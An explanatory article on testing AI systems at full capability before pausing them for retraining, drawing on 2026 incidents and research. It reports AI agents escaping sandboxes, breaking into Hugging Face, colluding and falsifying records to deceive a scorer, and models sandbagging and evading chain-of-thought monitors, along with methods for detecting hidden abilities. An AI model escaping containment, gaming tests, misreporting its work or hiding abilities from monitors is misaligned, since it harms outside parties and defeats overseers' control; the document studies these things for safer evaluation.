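# Evaluating AI systems at full intended capability before they are paused for retraining or repair

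## What does it mean to test an AI system at full intended capability before a pause?

Developers sometimes stop an AI system that has shown a fault, change it and restart it. Testing the system at full intended capability means measuring what it can do before the fault is fixed, under the conditions planned for its use and with its abilities drawn out as far as testers know how. The results give developers a baseline, so they can run the same tests on the repaired system to see whether the fault is gone and what else has changed. No established field goes by this name. The methods come from capability evaluation, research on the side effects of retraining, the statistics of testing and AI companies' own procedures.

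Testing "before a pause" means testing before the system is retrained or repaired. A developer with time to plan can run the tests while the system is still in service. After a dangerous failure, the developer will probably halt ordinary use at once and test the system in isolation before repairing it.

### Model, harness and system

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training keeps changing the weights, so developers save copies, called checkpoints, along the way. Anyone who has a checkpoint can run and test it later, even if training has since continued. Outsiders can examine checkpoints too. The blogger thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI included checkpoints in the access it offered to four independent assessors in November 2026.

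A model's weights do nothing until software runs them. The harness is the software around the model that supplies instructions, tools, memory and permissions. The model, harness and safeguards together make up the system that people use.

A coding agent, a system that writes and runs software with little supervision, shows the difference clearly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model built to work alone for very long periods. One internal test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model developed a new schedule for lowering the learning rate (the size of each adjustment during training) and improved the result significantly.

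In a plain chat window, the same model could propose such a schedule but could not train anything with it, find that it failed and try a variant. With a tool that runs code, the model can test its proposal, and with a day of running time it can run many experiments. Permissions determine where the results can go. OpenAI had told the agent to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, and had confined it to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. The agent got out and published them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, where the benchmark's instructions called for submissions. It needed about an hour to find a way past the restrictions, so testers who stopped every run at thirty minutes would have recorded no breach.

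### Three readings of the phrase

"Full intended capability" can refer to the planned configuration, to the elicited maximum or to a forecast. Each calls for different work.

To test a system in its planned configuration, testers give it the tools, permissions, running time and computing power that its users will have, because a failure may appear only under those conditions. OpenAI's existing tests had missed the coding agent's failures, and the company concluded that an evaluation should match real use in the kind and length of its tasks. Deployment Simulation, described in The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, is another attempt to get close to real use. Researchers at OpenAI took about 1.3 million past conversations with earlier models and had a new model write the next reply in each. Where the frequency of a type of misbehaviour changed markedly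 between versions, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for standard tests. This is good evidence that the method works for chat, but writing a single reply is not much like the extended work of a long-running agent.

The elicited maximum is the most that testers can bring out of a model through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or extra training, regardless of what ordinary users will get. This process is called elicitation. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), the company's procedure for judging whether a model could contribute to severe harm, testers try to approximate what a determined adversary could extract. They use the highest settings, the best available scaffolds (harness software) and a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds. Evaluators often use such "helpful-only"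 versions, which lack the public model's guardrails, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*. Under the framework, testers should also fine-tune the model, or train it further on selected material, if OpenAI plans to release the weights. OpenAI still treats the result as a lower bound, because someone may later find a better technique. In May 2026, the company wrote that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

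Even with better tools and no refusals, the maximum capability that testers elicit can fall below what the model does in its planned configuration if they give it too little time, such as two hours when users will allow two weeks. The more useful definition therefore takes the tools, permissions, running time and computing power from the planned use, and the effort at elicitation from adversarial testing.

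Permissions complicate testing at full intended capability because they are often also safeguards. OpenAI counts restricted permissions among the protections against a misaligned model, one that acts against its developer's intentions. A test under the planned permissions therefore measures the model and the restriction together. If the restriction fails, as the sandbox did with the coding agent, the result no longer describes what the system can do. Testers need another run, with wider permissions inside a sealed environment, to learn what the restriction was preventing.

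When a developer interrupts a training run, it may care less about the checkpoint than about the model that the finished run would produce. Nobody can test that model, but developers can estimate its abilities. Under the *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework* from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, a developer tests its most advanced models during development and fits scaling laws, which are curves that relate performance to computing power. It uses these curves to forecast how much training its models would need to cross a set threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that in August the company was holding back its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, while it studied smaller runs. Either method could fail, the first if the curve does not continue and the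 second if the large run behaves differently from the small ones.

Most questions about repair concern the planned configuration, tested with full elicitation. They include why a developer should test the faulty system, what to record, whether a repair that used the discovered failures can be trusted, and how the system should return to use. The question of how to bring out everything a system can do concerns the elicited maximum. What testers can still conclude from earlier results after retraining depends on both, since retraining may make an ability harder to reach without removing it. Deciding which changes call for a new evaluation also involves both, because a new tool changes what users get and releasing the weights changes what an adversary could extract. The forecast matters only when a pause interrupts a run and the developer has to decide whether to continue.

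### Capability, propensity and safeguard evaluations

A capability evaluation tests what a system can do. Testers might give the coding agent a day and a fixed amount of computing power and record how few training steps it needs. They might also directly ask it to find a flaw in a practice network. Other capability tests measure how well people perform with a model's help. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes exercises in which novices work through a simulated threat with and without access to a model. The difference in their success shows how much the model contributed.

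A propensity evaluation tests what a system tends to do when it has a choice. Testers could tell the same agent to post its results in one place, leave a conflicting instruction in the task materials and count how often it posts elsewhere. The count is meaningful only if the agent is able to post elsewhere. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several such tests, including tests of whether agents bypass explicit denials, conceal obstacles from users or exceed their permissions.

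The result is a rate, which can be compared before and after a repair. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation, made this comparison for covert actions, which they defined as deliberately withholding or distorting task-relevant information. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that the rate in the company's o3 model fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent after retraining. Rare but serious failures remained, and OpenAI warned that the models' growing ability to recognise tests may have distorted the figures.

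The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness, and it is widespread. When researchers asked a model whether it was being tested, it correctly identified standard safety tests at least 98.9 per cent of the time, according to The Decoder. The effect of this awareness on behaviour is harder to predict. OpenAI found that models which often reason about the evaluation respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one would expect if they behaved better when they thought they were being tested. Models that scored better in the tests still tended to do better in real use, so comparisons between models may be reliable even when the absolute rates are not. Comparing a model before and after a repair is less reliable, because retraining may have changed how readily it recognises a test.

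A safeguard evaluation tests whether refusals, filters and monitors stop harmful actions. After the coding agent's failures, OpenAI built a monitor that follows a whole session and can halt it. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the agent had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. These results support the claim that the safeguards improved, but they don't show by how much, because OpenAI published no counts and a replay does not always lead the agent to the same misbehaviour.

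### What a developer can pause and what it can repair

A developer can pause training, internal use or public access. OpenAI did all three in 2026. It halted reinforcement learning on models meant for release, withdrew the coding agent from its own staff, and dropped the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests. OpenAI still hoped to train the underlying model further, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. A pause doesn't always follow a fault. Anthropic said that its decision to delay the first stage of training for new models by six weeks was independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

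A pause can stop evaluation as well as training. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that OpenAI halted both for its most capable models in September 2026. That may be justified if the test environment is itself the weak point. But a developer that cannot run the system cannot measure a baseline, so a repair made during the pause can only be compared with older results. During its August slowdown, OpenAI prioritized safety and alignment work in the move to more secure environments, which would shorten such a gap in testing.

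A developer can repair an AI system by changing its weights or what surrounds them. Retraining changes the weights through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities). Outside the weights, a developer can change the harness, for instance by narrowing permissions. It can also change the filters that block certain requests or outputs, or the monitors that check for signs of trouble and raise an alarm or stop the work. OpenAI combined several repairs for the coding agent, training the model to remember instructions over long sessions, adding the monitor and giving users a better view of the agent's actions. After so many changes at once, it is hard to attribute safer behaviour in use to any one of them.

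Repairs can affect an AI system's ability even when they don't change its weights. For example, an agent will finish less work if a monitor keeps halting it. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious and then had to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

### The sequence

The order of work is as follows.

1. **Stop.** The developer halts the training or use in which the fault appeared.
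2. **Save the checkpoint.** It keeps the faulty weights in a form that testers can run again.
3. **Run the baseline evaluation.** Testers measure capability, propensity and safeguards on the unrepaired system, in isolation.
4. **Repair.** The developer changes the weights, the harness, the filters or the monitors.
5. **Test again.** Testers repeat the baseline tests under the same conditions and add new ones.
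6. **Resume in stages.** Access widens step by step, and the developer keeps the means to stop again.

The isolation in the third step matters because a model under test can break into outside systems. Transformer reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models running without guardrails in a test of hacking ability broke into a database of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools.

This sequence combines several separate practices and is not an existing standard. The staged return resembles the process in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), where a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before public release. The *Preparedness Framework* is a precedent for renewed testing, since it applies again when a significant change in the conditions of use makes an earlier report unreliable. For interrupted training, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases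 for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run.

OpenAI's handling of the coding agent comes closest to the full process. The company paused internal use, built tests from the failures, changed the model and its safeguards, replayed the earlier situations and restored limited access. It does not describe a broad baseline evaluation of the agent before the repair. The replay could show that the new safeguards caught more of the known misbehaviour, but not whether the agent had lost useful abilities or picked up a fault nobody had seen before.

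## Why test the faulty system before repairing it?

Testing a faulty system before repairing it delays the fix. The delay can be worthwhile because a repair may destroy evidence of how bad the fault was and how far it reached. But a system running at full capability can also do damage during the tests, as OpenAI's models did in July 2026.

### What the baseline is for

Without a baseline from the faulty system, nobody can tell what a repair changed. Suppose a repaired agent exceeds its permissions in 20 of 1,000 test runs. The repair removed most of the fault if the unrepaired agent did so in 200 of 1,000 runs under the same conditions, but achieved nothing if it did so in 20. Measuring changes in useful abilities also requires a baseline. An agent that now finishes 60 of 100 tasks has lost a third of its earlier performance if it used to finish 90, and none if it used to finish 60. Tests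 from before release seldom provide this baseline, because they usually missed the fault that later appeared in use.

The baseline test also has to be strong enough to show the fault. Testers who narrow the permissions, shorten the runs or leave every safeguard on may miss the fault or understate its reach. After the July incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises infrastructure outside its task. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the rate of such behaviour can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs in ChatGPT's own harness with its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before any task. This is good news about ChatGPT, but it also shows how easily a test can miss a fault. If a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of runs with a bare prompt, a hundredfold drop leaves 0.1 per cent, and a test of 100 runs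 would have about a 90 per cent chance of recording no misbehaviour. The model could still misbehave in 10 per cent of runs if someone later put it in a different harness.

Limiting a system's running time can hide a fault in the same way. OpenAI found that its agents were more likely to join in the misconduct when they had larger reasoning budgets, some far beyond what its products allow. Testing at product settings would have better reflected customers' experience but understated what the models did inside the company.

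Test results also help a developer decide how much to pause. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that in August 2026, internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, then an unreleased model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company slowed Astra's development and paused only the internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements.

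After the July incident, OpenAI shut down all work with the family of research models behind the attack, and then all training and use of models derived from the main one. That was reasonable, because a second internal model with different later training had also gained administrator access to one of the company's systems. A developer that doesn't know which models share a fault has to stop all those likely to have it. It can then test them separately and bring back those without the fault.

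Even if the developer keeps the weights, some of the evidence disappears when the surroundings change, because a checkpoint does not preserve the tools, the prompts, the other agents running at the time or the state of outside services. In early July, OpenAI rebuilt an internal software service that its agents were misusing, which erased the messages the agents had left there for one another. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) drew on about 1,300 transcripts, only one of them from before the rebuild. METR also could not run the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it and closed it even to its own researchers. According to The Decoder, METR says a thorough investigation would need outside researchers to be able to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations.

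### As-found testing in engineering

Engineers who maintain instruments and safety equipment already test before they adjust. At the calibration laboratory of Fluke, which makes measuring instruments, technicians take "as-found" readings, adjust the instrument if it falls outside the limits, and then take "as-left" readings. NIST's *SOP 1* (2019), a procedure from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, requires calibration reports to give the results from before and after any repair or adjustment. ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, has the same rule, though NIST (2018) notes that it applies only if the results are available. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objects to servicing equipment just before its test, which it calls preconditioning. The NRC's *Preconditioning of Structures, Systems, and Components Before Determining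 Operability* (1998) describes a plant that lubricated the stems of four safety valves before timing how fast they moved. Fresh lubricant could let a sticking valve pass, and the NRC issued a violation. The guidance adds that a test after maintenance gives a new baseline but does not show that the equipment would have worked during the preceding months. Similarly, testing an AI system only after repair would not show what the faulty version might have done while people were using it.

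Once a plant lubricates a valve, it can no longer test the valve's earlier condition, but an AI developer can copy the weights, repair one copy and test the other. The developer can therefore run an as-found test even after the repair, if it kept the original checkpoint and can recreate the conditions. Testing also leaves the saved weights unchanged, whereas opening a stuck valve to test it may free it.

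The test environment is harder to restore than the model. When OpenAI's second internal model gained administrator access, it used material that earlier agents had left behind. Testers therefore need a fresh environment for each run as well as an untouched copy of the model.

### When harm is already under way

A developer can cut off users' access to a harmful system immediately and still collect a baseline. Testers can run the saved checkpoint days or weeks later, as long as they do so before the repair.

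An emergency stop can still destroy some evidence. Responders may have to revoke passwords or disconnect a service within minutes, which alters the system that testers wanted to measure. If copying the configuration first would prolong the harm, responders should make the changes and accept a less faithful test.

Keeping a dangerous checkpoint is also risky because someone might steal it or start it by mistake. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident (2026), the company had reported all work with the research family shut down by 23 July, but it had to shut down another checkpoint from that family on 29 July. It has since moved the checkpoints into restricted storage.

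### What happened in the Hugging Face incident

A more serious objection is that the test itself may cause the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit a weakness in a piece of software. The company had launched tens of thousands of agents on several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available to the public, and a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. These were routine capability evaluations, unrelated to any planned repair, but a test of a model's full hacking ability before repair would look much the same.

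OpenAI had switched off the classifiers, the filters that stop its public models from pursuing dangerous hacking work, because they would have prevented the tests from measuring what the models could do. The agents also ran without the system prompts that customers' versions receive and without auto-review, in which a second model checks risky actions before they go ahead. OpenAI had monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, but was not running them on these evaluations. The main remaining protection was the sandbox and its network controls.

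The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They ran code on 41 of its production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into an application run by a customer of the cloud provider Modal. Later they gained administrator access to a research cluster at OpenAI, which reported no effect on its customers' data or its products. METR found that about 1,200 agents that should have been working in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

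Nobody had told these agents to attack Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were probably impossible, and they looked for ways to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could deceive it. They had misunderstood the scorer, and OpenAI said that their efforts did not improve their results.

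The cheating also made the test results less reliable. METR found that agents had falsified records of their own actions in about 7 per cent of the transcripts, in what appeared to be small trials. In separate work, METR could not confidently assess GPT-5.6 Sol's abilities because the model tried to cheat so often, according to Fortune (2026). Removing safeguards lets a system do more, but testers still have to establish how it got its results.

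### The early signals

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm. On-call staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run but advised that the run did not need to stop. By 4 July the agents had disabled an internal service. Responders found that the agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and rebuilt the service. OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again the next day by another route.

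In early July, OpenAI removed the known weaknesses without first establishing how far the agents' behaviour extended, so it had no baseline for the repair. The leaders of the response also did not understand the significance of the messages between agents. A test in a sealed copy of the environment, with the known routes closed, might have shown that the agents would look for others. But it might not have, because some of this behaviour emerged only when many agents ran together for days.

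OpenAI concluded in its technical report that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and wrote in its shorter public account that they should have. It also estimates that its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for. METR did not judge the safeguards or the company's response, which were outside the agreed scope of its investigation. However, the one June transcript METR saw supports the view that there were early signs, because it shows an agent finding a message board that others were already using.

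### Did OpenAI underestimate its models?

OpenAI has not quite said this, but it concluded that certain controls needed strengthening "in light of the capabilities exhibited by the models involved". METR's findings suggest that testing agents individually would not have been enough. Together the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, partly because some of them ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk and shared what they learned. METR also warned that it would need further experiments to know how difficult these milestones were. The agents never found the general method of cheating they sought.

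The attack required at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had already expected leading models to be capable of something like it, based on expert assessments and hacking benchmarks. If Epoch AI is right, OpenAI had reason to build stronger containment before it ran the test. METR's finding is another reason to plan for what many copies can do together.

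Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed in the following weeks that their models had also hacked real systems during testing before release. The incident at OpenAI contributed to a two-week pause in some training. In *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, Forlini (2026) described this as the company's first such pause over safety. OpenAI says the largest run restarted only on 28 August.

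### When a full-strength test is justified

Testing a faulty system at full capability is worth the risk only if the result could change a decision, such as which models to stop, which repair to try or whether to return the system to use. A developer that has already decided to retire a model has less to learn from testing it, unless related models may share the fault.

The test environment has to withstand the ability being tested. Since the incident, OpenAI has been building several independent layers of isolation, assuming that any one of them may fail. Testers need to know roughly what a system can do before they can choose the containment, but that is what the test is meant to find out. Testers can begin with a few agents, short runs and imitation services, then increase the scale as long as the containment holds. Small runs may not reveal what hundreds of agents would do together, so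 each increase needs its own check.

Testers should also remove only the safeguards that would hide what they want to measure. A test of hacking ability requires removing a filter that blocks hacking, but a monitor that reads the model's reasoning and alerts staff can stay on, because it does not limit the model until somebody stops the run. In July OpenAI could have kept its monitors on without weakening the test. It now requires them for all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The company expects staff responding to the most severe alerts to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Forlini points out that a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe its aims, so these monitors cannot replace the sandbox.

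Testers should also check the tasks themselves, because an agent with an impossible task and no acceptable way to give up can only fail or cheat. They can remove tasks they know are broken and count it as correct when an agent reports that a task cannot be done. They should be more careful about removing tasks merely because no model has solved them, since a more capable model might.

If the containment is not good enough, a weaker test is the better choice. Testers can withhold dangerous tools, replace outside services with imitations or limit the number of agents, and treat the measured ability as a minimum. The NRC similarly allows a plant to service equipment before a test to protect people or machinery, if the protection outweighs the value of an as-found result and the plant has evaluated and documented the decision in advance. An AI developer could likewise record beforehand what it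 is weakening, why, and which questions the test will leave open. A weaker test is also enough for many ordinary faults. For example, developers can find out why a customer-service chatbot quotes the wrong refund without giving it internet access or a week of running time.

The developer should not run the test when the test environment has itself failed and there is no safe replacement, or when an escape could do severe harm and the result would not affect the repair. In July, OpenAI had good reason to block ExploitGym and lock away the research model once it understood what had happened. The decision left some questions unanswered, including whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. An encrypted checkpoint makes it possible to investigate those questions later, in an environment that can contain the model.

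## How is everything a system can do brought out in a test?

Sealing off a faulty system makes the test safer, but it doesn't make the system perform at its best. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, distinguish the abilities a model exhibits from those it possesses. A model exhibits an ability if it responds well across a representative range of tasks. It possesses the ability if some reasonable prompt would bring out such responses, and a prompt is reasonable if it doesn't supply the ability itself. For example, testers checking whether a model can translate French words may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but they must not give it a French–English dictionary. Elicitation narrows the gap between what the model exhibits and what it possesses, but testers can rarely prove they have closed it, because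 a prompt they haven't tried might bring out more.

### Refusals, prompts, tools and time

Testers usually deal with refusals first, because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra correctly answered 63 per cent of a 60-question test of practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological threats, below OpenAI's warning level of 80 per cent. The score rose to 90 per cent when OpenAI counted every refusal or deliberately incomplete answer as correct. Astra's real knowledge probably lies between the two figures. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, instead leaves refused questions out of the score. The resulting score is accurate only if the model would have done about as well on the refused questions as on the rest.

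A helpful-only version avoids this guesswork, but it is a different model and does not always score higher. In a test of predicting how mutations change a protein's function, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version 0.35. In another test, on how viruses enter cells, Astra scored 0.42 and the helpful-only version 0.45. Testers who can run both versions should do so and keep both results.

The wording of the prompt also affects performance. Greenblatt and colleagues cite work by Perez and colleagues, who found that some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated. Testers can vary the instructions, show the model worked examples and let it reason before it answers. They should also read the transcripts of failed runs. A model that solved the problem but put the answer in the wrong format needs clearer instructions, and its failure is weak evidence about its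 ability.

An agent also needs suitable tools and a good harness. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template policy for developers that trail the leading companies, asks testers to work as hard as a malicious actor who had the model's weights and code. It also asks them to give the model any tools that improve its odds of success and to try having several agents work together. OpenAI came close to this in its longest hacking tests of Astra. It ran the model in Codex, its harness for coding agents, with web access and up to 64 subagents, which are additional agents that handle parts of the task.

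Running time can decide the result. In one of these tests, Astra took 29 hours to break into a web browser, so an eight-hour test would have recorded a failure. Testers also limit the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. On ExploitGym, the hacking benchmark from the July incident, OpenAI set no time limit for Astra but capped the tokens, then plotted the success rate against tokens used. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the test ended too early. A curve also makes it easier to compare a repaired model with the original, because retraining may change how many tokens a model uses on a task. With a single low cap, a model that has only become more concise could look more capable.

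### Repeated attempts

Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one that fails a task may succeed on another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has probability p of succeeding on each attempt, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k. With a 2 per cent chance of success each time, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13 per cent, which leaves an 87 per cent chance of at least one success. With ten attempts, the chance of at least one success is only about 18 per cent, so a tester who stopped there would probably conclude that the model couldn't do the task.

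Evaluators call the share of tasks solved at least once in k attempts "pass@k". On SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out how a program functions without its source code, OpenAI reports that Astra solved 99.2 per cent of the challenges within four attempts, compared with 68.7 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, found that Astra solved nine of ten long hacking challenges at least once, although its average success rate was 59 per cent. The higher figure better indicates what an attacker could do, because an attacker can keep trying and will know when a break-in has worked. The average is more useful to a customer who relies on an agent's first answer. Repeated attempts also help less when success is hard to recognise, because someone has to pick out the good result, such as an excellent report among a hundred drafts.

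The formula fails when the attempts are not independent. If testers make the model always choose its most likely next word, it will give nearly the same answer each time, so 100 attempts will reveal little more than one. Attempts can also affect one another. The agents in the July incident shared what they had learned, which can help later attempts succeed but can also spread a mistake to all of them.

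Averaging success rates across tasks causes a less obvious error. Suppose a model has a 4 per cent chance of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance of solving another 50. Its average is 2 per cent, so the formula predicts that it would solve 87 per cent of the tasks within 100 attempts at each. It would actually solve about 49 per cent, because more attempts do not help with the tasks it cannot solve. Testers should therefore repeat each task and record its successes separately.

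### Fine-tuning and the lower bound

Testers can also train a copy of the model on the task, either by showing it correct solutions or by rewarding it when it succeeds. This fine-tuning can bring out abilities that no known prompt reaches, but it can also teach the model new ones. The two effects are hard to tell apart, though the amount of training is a clue. One demonstration can hardly teach a model to program, so a large improvement after a single example suggests that the model already had most of the ability. Testers can't draw that conclusion after a long training run.

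Even with fine-tuning, the best score that testers find is only a lower bound on what the system can do, because it might do better under conditions they didn't try. METR's template is meant to make failures more informative. Testers look for tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do. If the model still fails them after a serious effort at elicitation, it very probably lacks the dangerous ability too.

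A score is a valid lower bound on ability only if the successes are genuine. In a test that asked which of five proteins would bind to a target, OpenAI did not tell the model how many correct answers there were, but some unfinished versions of Astra worked out the number from the name of a setting in the test software. This was one reason OpenAI decided to retire the test. Choosing the highest of many results can also exaggerate ability, because the results differ partly by chance.

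### When a model underperforms on purpose

A model may conceal an ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer could train a model to do this, or a model could do it to pursue a goal of its own. It could also happen by accident, according to Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. A shallow attempt to make a model unlearn a dangerous ability might only teach the model to hide it. Training that removes only explicit refusals might similarly leave the model giving poor answers where it used to decline. Even a helpful-only version could therefore be concealing some of its abilities.

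Sandbagging is hard to study because researchers seldom know a model's true ability. To solve this problem, Greenblatt and colleagues built "password-locked" models, which they trained to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. The score with the password showed what the model could do, and the researchers measured how much of that performance they could recover without the password. For programming, they trained a model with about 7 billion weights to imitate one with about 1 billion. They also tested mathematics, multiple-choice questions, explanations of mistakes in code, and a simple artificial task.

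On tasks that required long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model little to learn from. Training on one group of problems also recovered performance on others, including some that the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers had only poor demonstrations but could recognise good answers, reinforcement learning still recovered most of the ability, provided the demonstrations they started from were not too poor.

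Fine-tuning never fully recovered the model's skill at explaining mistakes in code. When the demonstrations were often wrong, adding more did not make up for their poor quality. This is a serious limit for the most advanced models, because human experts may be unable to demonstrate a task that the model can secretly do better than they can.

*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also uses password-locked models to study elicitation. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a model that should be harder to unlock, because its training changes its internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. The researchers write the opening of the model's answer for it, which partly restores the hidden ability without any training. They then use the resulting difference in internal activity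 to look for the parts of the model involved. Their method does not use the password, since an evaluator who knew it would not need elicitation.

In a real evaluation, testers would not know whether a model was sandbagging, meaning deliberately performing below its ability. Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, studied this problem by running a contest. A red team prepared five models. Two scored at least 10 percentage points higher on one or more tests when given a password. Without it, one underperformed on many tests and the other only on a hacking exercise. The other three models did not sandbag, although two had distracting habits such as switching languages. A blue team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests.

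The blue team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three honest models and concluded that the only model fit for release was the one sandbagging on many tests.

The organisers then gave the blue team another 80 person-hours and allowed it to fine-tune the models. A single correct demonstration raised the broadly sandbagging model's scores enough for the team to identify it. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it ran out of time to train the other sandbagging model on the hacking exercise, the only test where that model was hiding anything, and became less suspicious of the model. The final result was two correct out of five. Later analysis showed that one demonstration of the right task would have exposed the other sandbagging model as well.

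Neither demonstrations of other tasks nor training against refusals worked. Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking spreads from one group of problems to another, but the red team in the later study designed its models to resist the blue team, and one model hid its ability very selectively. Testers should therefore fine-tune on the task they want to measure and not rely on the effect spreading.

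Fine-tuning sometimes raised the scores of honest models too, so an improvement does not prove that a model was sandbagging. This matters less for a baseline, where testers mainly need to know what the model can do. They can fine-tune copies of the faulty and repaired models in the same way and compare the results.

Taylor and colleagues are cautious about their success with fine-tuning. They had only ten models, including those from a trial round, and one blue team. Both sandbagging models in the final contest came from the same original model. A password-locked model may also be easier to unlock than one that decides for itself when to underperform.

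In September 2026, OpenAI reported that its monitors could not reliably catch sandbagging by Astra. Researchers instructed Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol to underperform on 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects. Both models complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent. A monitor then read their chains of thought for signs of sandbagging. When the instructions also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11 per cent of Astra's. On an internal programming test, it caught none of Astra's, while the first layer of the monitoring system OpenAI uses in practice, which also covers a model's actions, caught about 2 per cent.

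OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that these findings come largely from tests in which researchers told the model to evade monitoring. They show that Astra can sandbag undetected, not that it tends to. When the researchers told Astra to underperform and mentioned the monitor, but did not ask it to evade the monitor, the monitor did about as well as before. Still, testers can no longer treat innocent-looking reasoning as good evidence that a low score reflects the model's real ability. Fine-tuning is the better check, but the evidence for it comes from much simpler cases, in which researchers had deliberately locked older models.

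### How OpenAI assessed Astra's hacking ability

A model reaches the "Critical" level of hacking ability in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that it can find previously unknown flaws in many well-protected, important systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. The second is that it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It described the evidence as preliminary on 18 August and announced on 1 September that Astra met the threshold.

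These announcements required different evidence. Establishing an ability requires genuine successes, while ruling it out requires showing that the model still fails after testers have made a serious effort to help it succeed. When the evidence does neither, a developer may have to act without knowing whether the model has the ability, as OpenAI did in August.

Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, even at the lowest reasoning setting that OpenAI tried. The benchmark contains 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a description of each flaw and the code that fixed it, and must develop a working attack. It gets partial credit for intermediate steps, and testers combine the results of five attempts.

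The perfect score was of limited use because the flaws were already public, and Astra might have learned about them in training, a problem known as contamination. In one task, Astra failed to develop an attack from the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and succeeded with that. A score of 100 per cent also does not measure how far a model's ability exceeds the test.

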